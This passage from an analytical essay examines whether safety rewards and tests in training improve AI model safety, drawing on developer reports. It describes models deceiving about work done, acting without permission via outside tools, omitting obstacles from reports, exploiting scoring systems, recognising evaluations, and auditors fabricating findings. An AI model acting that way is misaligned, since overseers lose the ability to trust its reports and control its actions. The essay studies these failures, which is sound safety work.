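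Fewer flags can mean less misbehaviour or less detection. If a monitor caught 90% of Sol's violations but only 45% of Astra's, flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often. A drop in detection that large seems unlikely in ordinary work, because OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors came largely from tests that instructed the model to do so. Still, a developer needs to check the monitor's accuracy on the new model before using the number of flags to measure safety.

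Astra is also more capable than Sol, which may help it tell harmless requests from dangerous ones. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the pretraining data, the grading or the greater capability.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, also describes strengthening safeguards "across all stages of the training process". These safeguards include monitoring and containment, which observe or restrict a model without rewarding it. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company also says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

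A review like this measures safety repeatedly but puts much less pressure on the model than a reward does. A developer that rejects three out of four candidates is only selecting from a few finished models, whereas a reward can change the policy at every one of thousands of updates. Developers can therefore check safety from the beginning of training without rewarding it at every stage, as the critics oppose.

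### Rejecting GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways: it was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

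In 2025, OpenAI had mostly used its tests for deception to track progress. In this case, the results helped to stop a release, which is the use that MacDermott's calculation favours. Safety may not have been the only motive, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users.

OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. This resembles how Anthropic rewinds fine-tuning when an audit finds a problem. Starting again from the base model would not remove a fault already in that model. It is unclear from the reported regression whether the fault came from the base model, the rewards for completing tasks or the safety training.

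If a company trains a model directly on the tests, a later pass is weaker evidence that the model is aligned. Even without such training, a misaligned model can eventually pass by luck if the company keeps testing new candidates. If every candidate is misaligned and each independently has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of seven passes is 52%. The company can guard against this by testing the successful candidate again with a measure that was not used to choose between candidates.

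Public sources do not appear to establish whether OpenAI trained later models on the tests that GPT-6.1 had failed. The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November 2026. According to its system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. The tests could evidently still detect some dishonest reporting. If training had taught the model to pass every test of honesty without becoming honest, this result should have improved.

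According to the same card, GPT-6.2 showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. That makes good scores harder to trust, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores imply safety has fallen behind, since he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges facing models to grow. His conclusion is plausible, but it depends on how much the model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, which the scores don't measure.

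Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI systems, got a more favourable result when it measured how often models exploited a scoring system to get a high score without completing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model tested, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. The figures don't show which training methods produced this difference. GPT-6.2 can also usually avoid these exploits and still leave problems out of its reports, so a developer needs to measure both.

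### Tests built from failures at work

OpenAI reported one case in which better test results coincided with better behaviour outside the tests. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that OpenAI first gave to a limited number of employees. The model failed in ways the existing tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access. The company then built new tests from these failures and worked to reduce the model's tendency to take unwanted actions without permission.

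OpenAI says improving on these tests led to safer behaviour when the model returned to use. Real use is a better check than the tests because it includes situations the test designers did not choose. The result is therefore some evidence for Subramani's view that developers can find the damage caused by one proxy and use another proxy to correct it.

But before restoring access, OpenAI also gave users more visibility and control and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions. An employee who can see what an agent is about to do may stop it before it does any harm, even if the agent is no better aligned. The phrase "improving on the evaluations" is also ambiguous. OpenAI may have trained on the tests themselves, which would be direct optimization against a safety measure, or only used them to choose between other changes, which would be closer to validation.

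### Auditors that learned to raise false alarms

*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026), published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, gives more detail about how a safety reward failed in a research run and how changing it helped. Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for worrying behaviour. Developers increasingly use automated auditors like this before they release a model, so the trained auditor was itself meant to become a safety measure.

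The first reward was a score for how concerning the auditor's findings were. The second was a pass/fail reward on target models whose instructions contained a hidden behaviour for the auditor to investigate. The auditor learned to exploit both by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions that its investigation had not established. Someone who only counted the problems it reported might have thought it was improving.

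Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. This reward was harder to exploit, perhaps because a judge can recognise an unsupported claim more easily when it sees another account of the same target. They also had to include targets with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms rare. These targets made up half of each training batch in their best configuration and served the same purpose as harmless prompts in a safety reward for a chat model.

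The best configuration kept improving over three passes through the training data:

| Measure | Haiku after training | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the audit | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| Realism of the investigation | 14.0 | 13.1 |

Realism rose from 4.6 even though Rosu and Wang did not optimize it separately. The auditor also scored 99.6 on avoiding false alarms, and its skill carried over to harder targets whose hidden behaviour came from fine-tuning instead of written instructions. More optimization improved some things the reward did not directly measure, at least over three passes.

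The contrast with the first two rewards supports the critics' claim that a policy will exploit a poor safety measure, but not their claim that continued training must make matters worse. It also matters when choosing a judge for every stage of training, because a developer that rewarded a model for satisfying one of the early auditors would have trained it against an auditor that invented problems. Finding nothing planted in a safe model must also count as a success for the auditor.

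### What company records can't separate

Developers choose which of their results to publish, and they can only report the failures they notice. If a model had learned harmful behaviour from a safety reward and every test missed it, the company would record that run as a success. Developers' reports are therefore least useful for testing the critics' most serious prediction, that safety rewards will cause such hidden failures.

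Outsiders have checked some of the work. Besides Gray Swan's tests and Redwood Research's review, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Outside evaluations can correct a developer's account of how a finished model behaves, but can't show how it would have behaved after different training.

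Isolating the effect of a reward would require a control run. Rosu and Wang compared auditors trained with different rewards, but OpenAI doesn't report a control run in its account of the GPT-4o update or its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-4o, the control would be the same update without the ratings reward. For GPT-6 Astra, separating the effect of the pretraining data from that of the grading would take four runs, one with neither change, one with each change alone, and one with both. Testing every combination of ten changes would take 1,024 runs.

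Companies are unlikely to run the four-way comparison on their largest models, but they could run it on small ones and publish a held-out judge's scores. The results might not carry over exactly to a frontier model, but they would show whether early data and later rewards make each other more effective, or whether one makes the other's flaws harder to detect.
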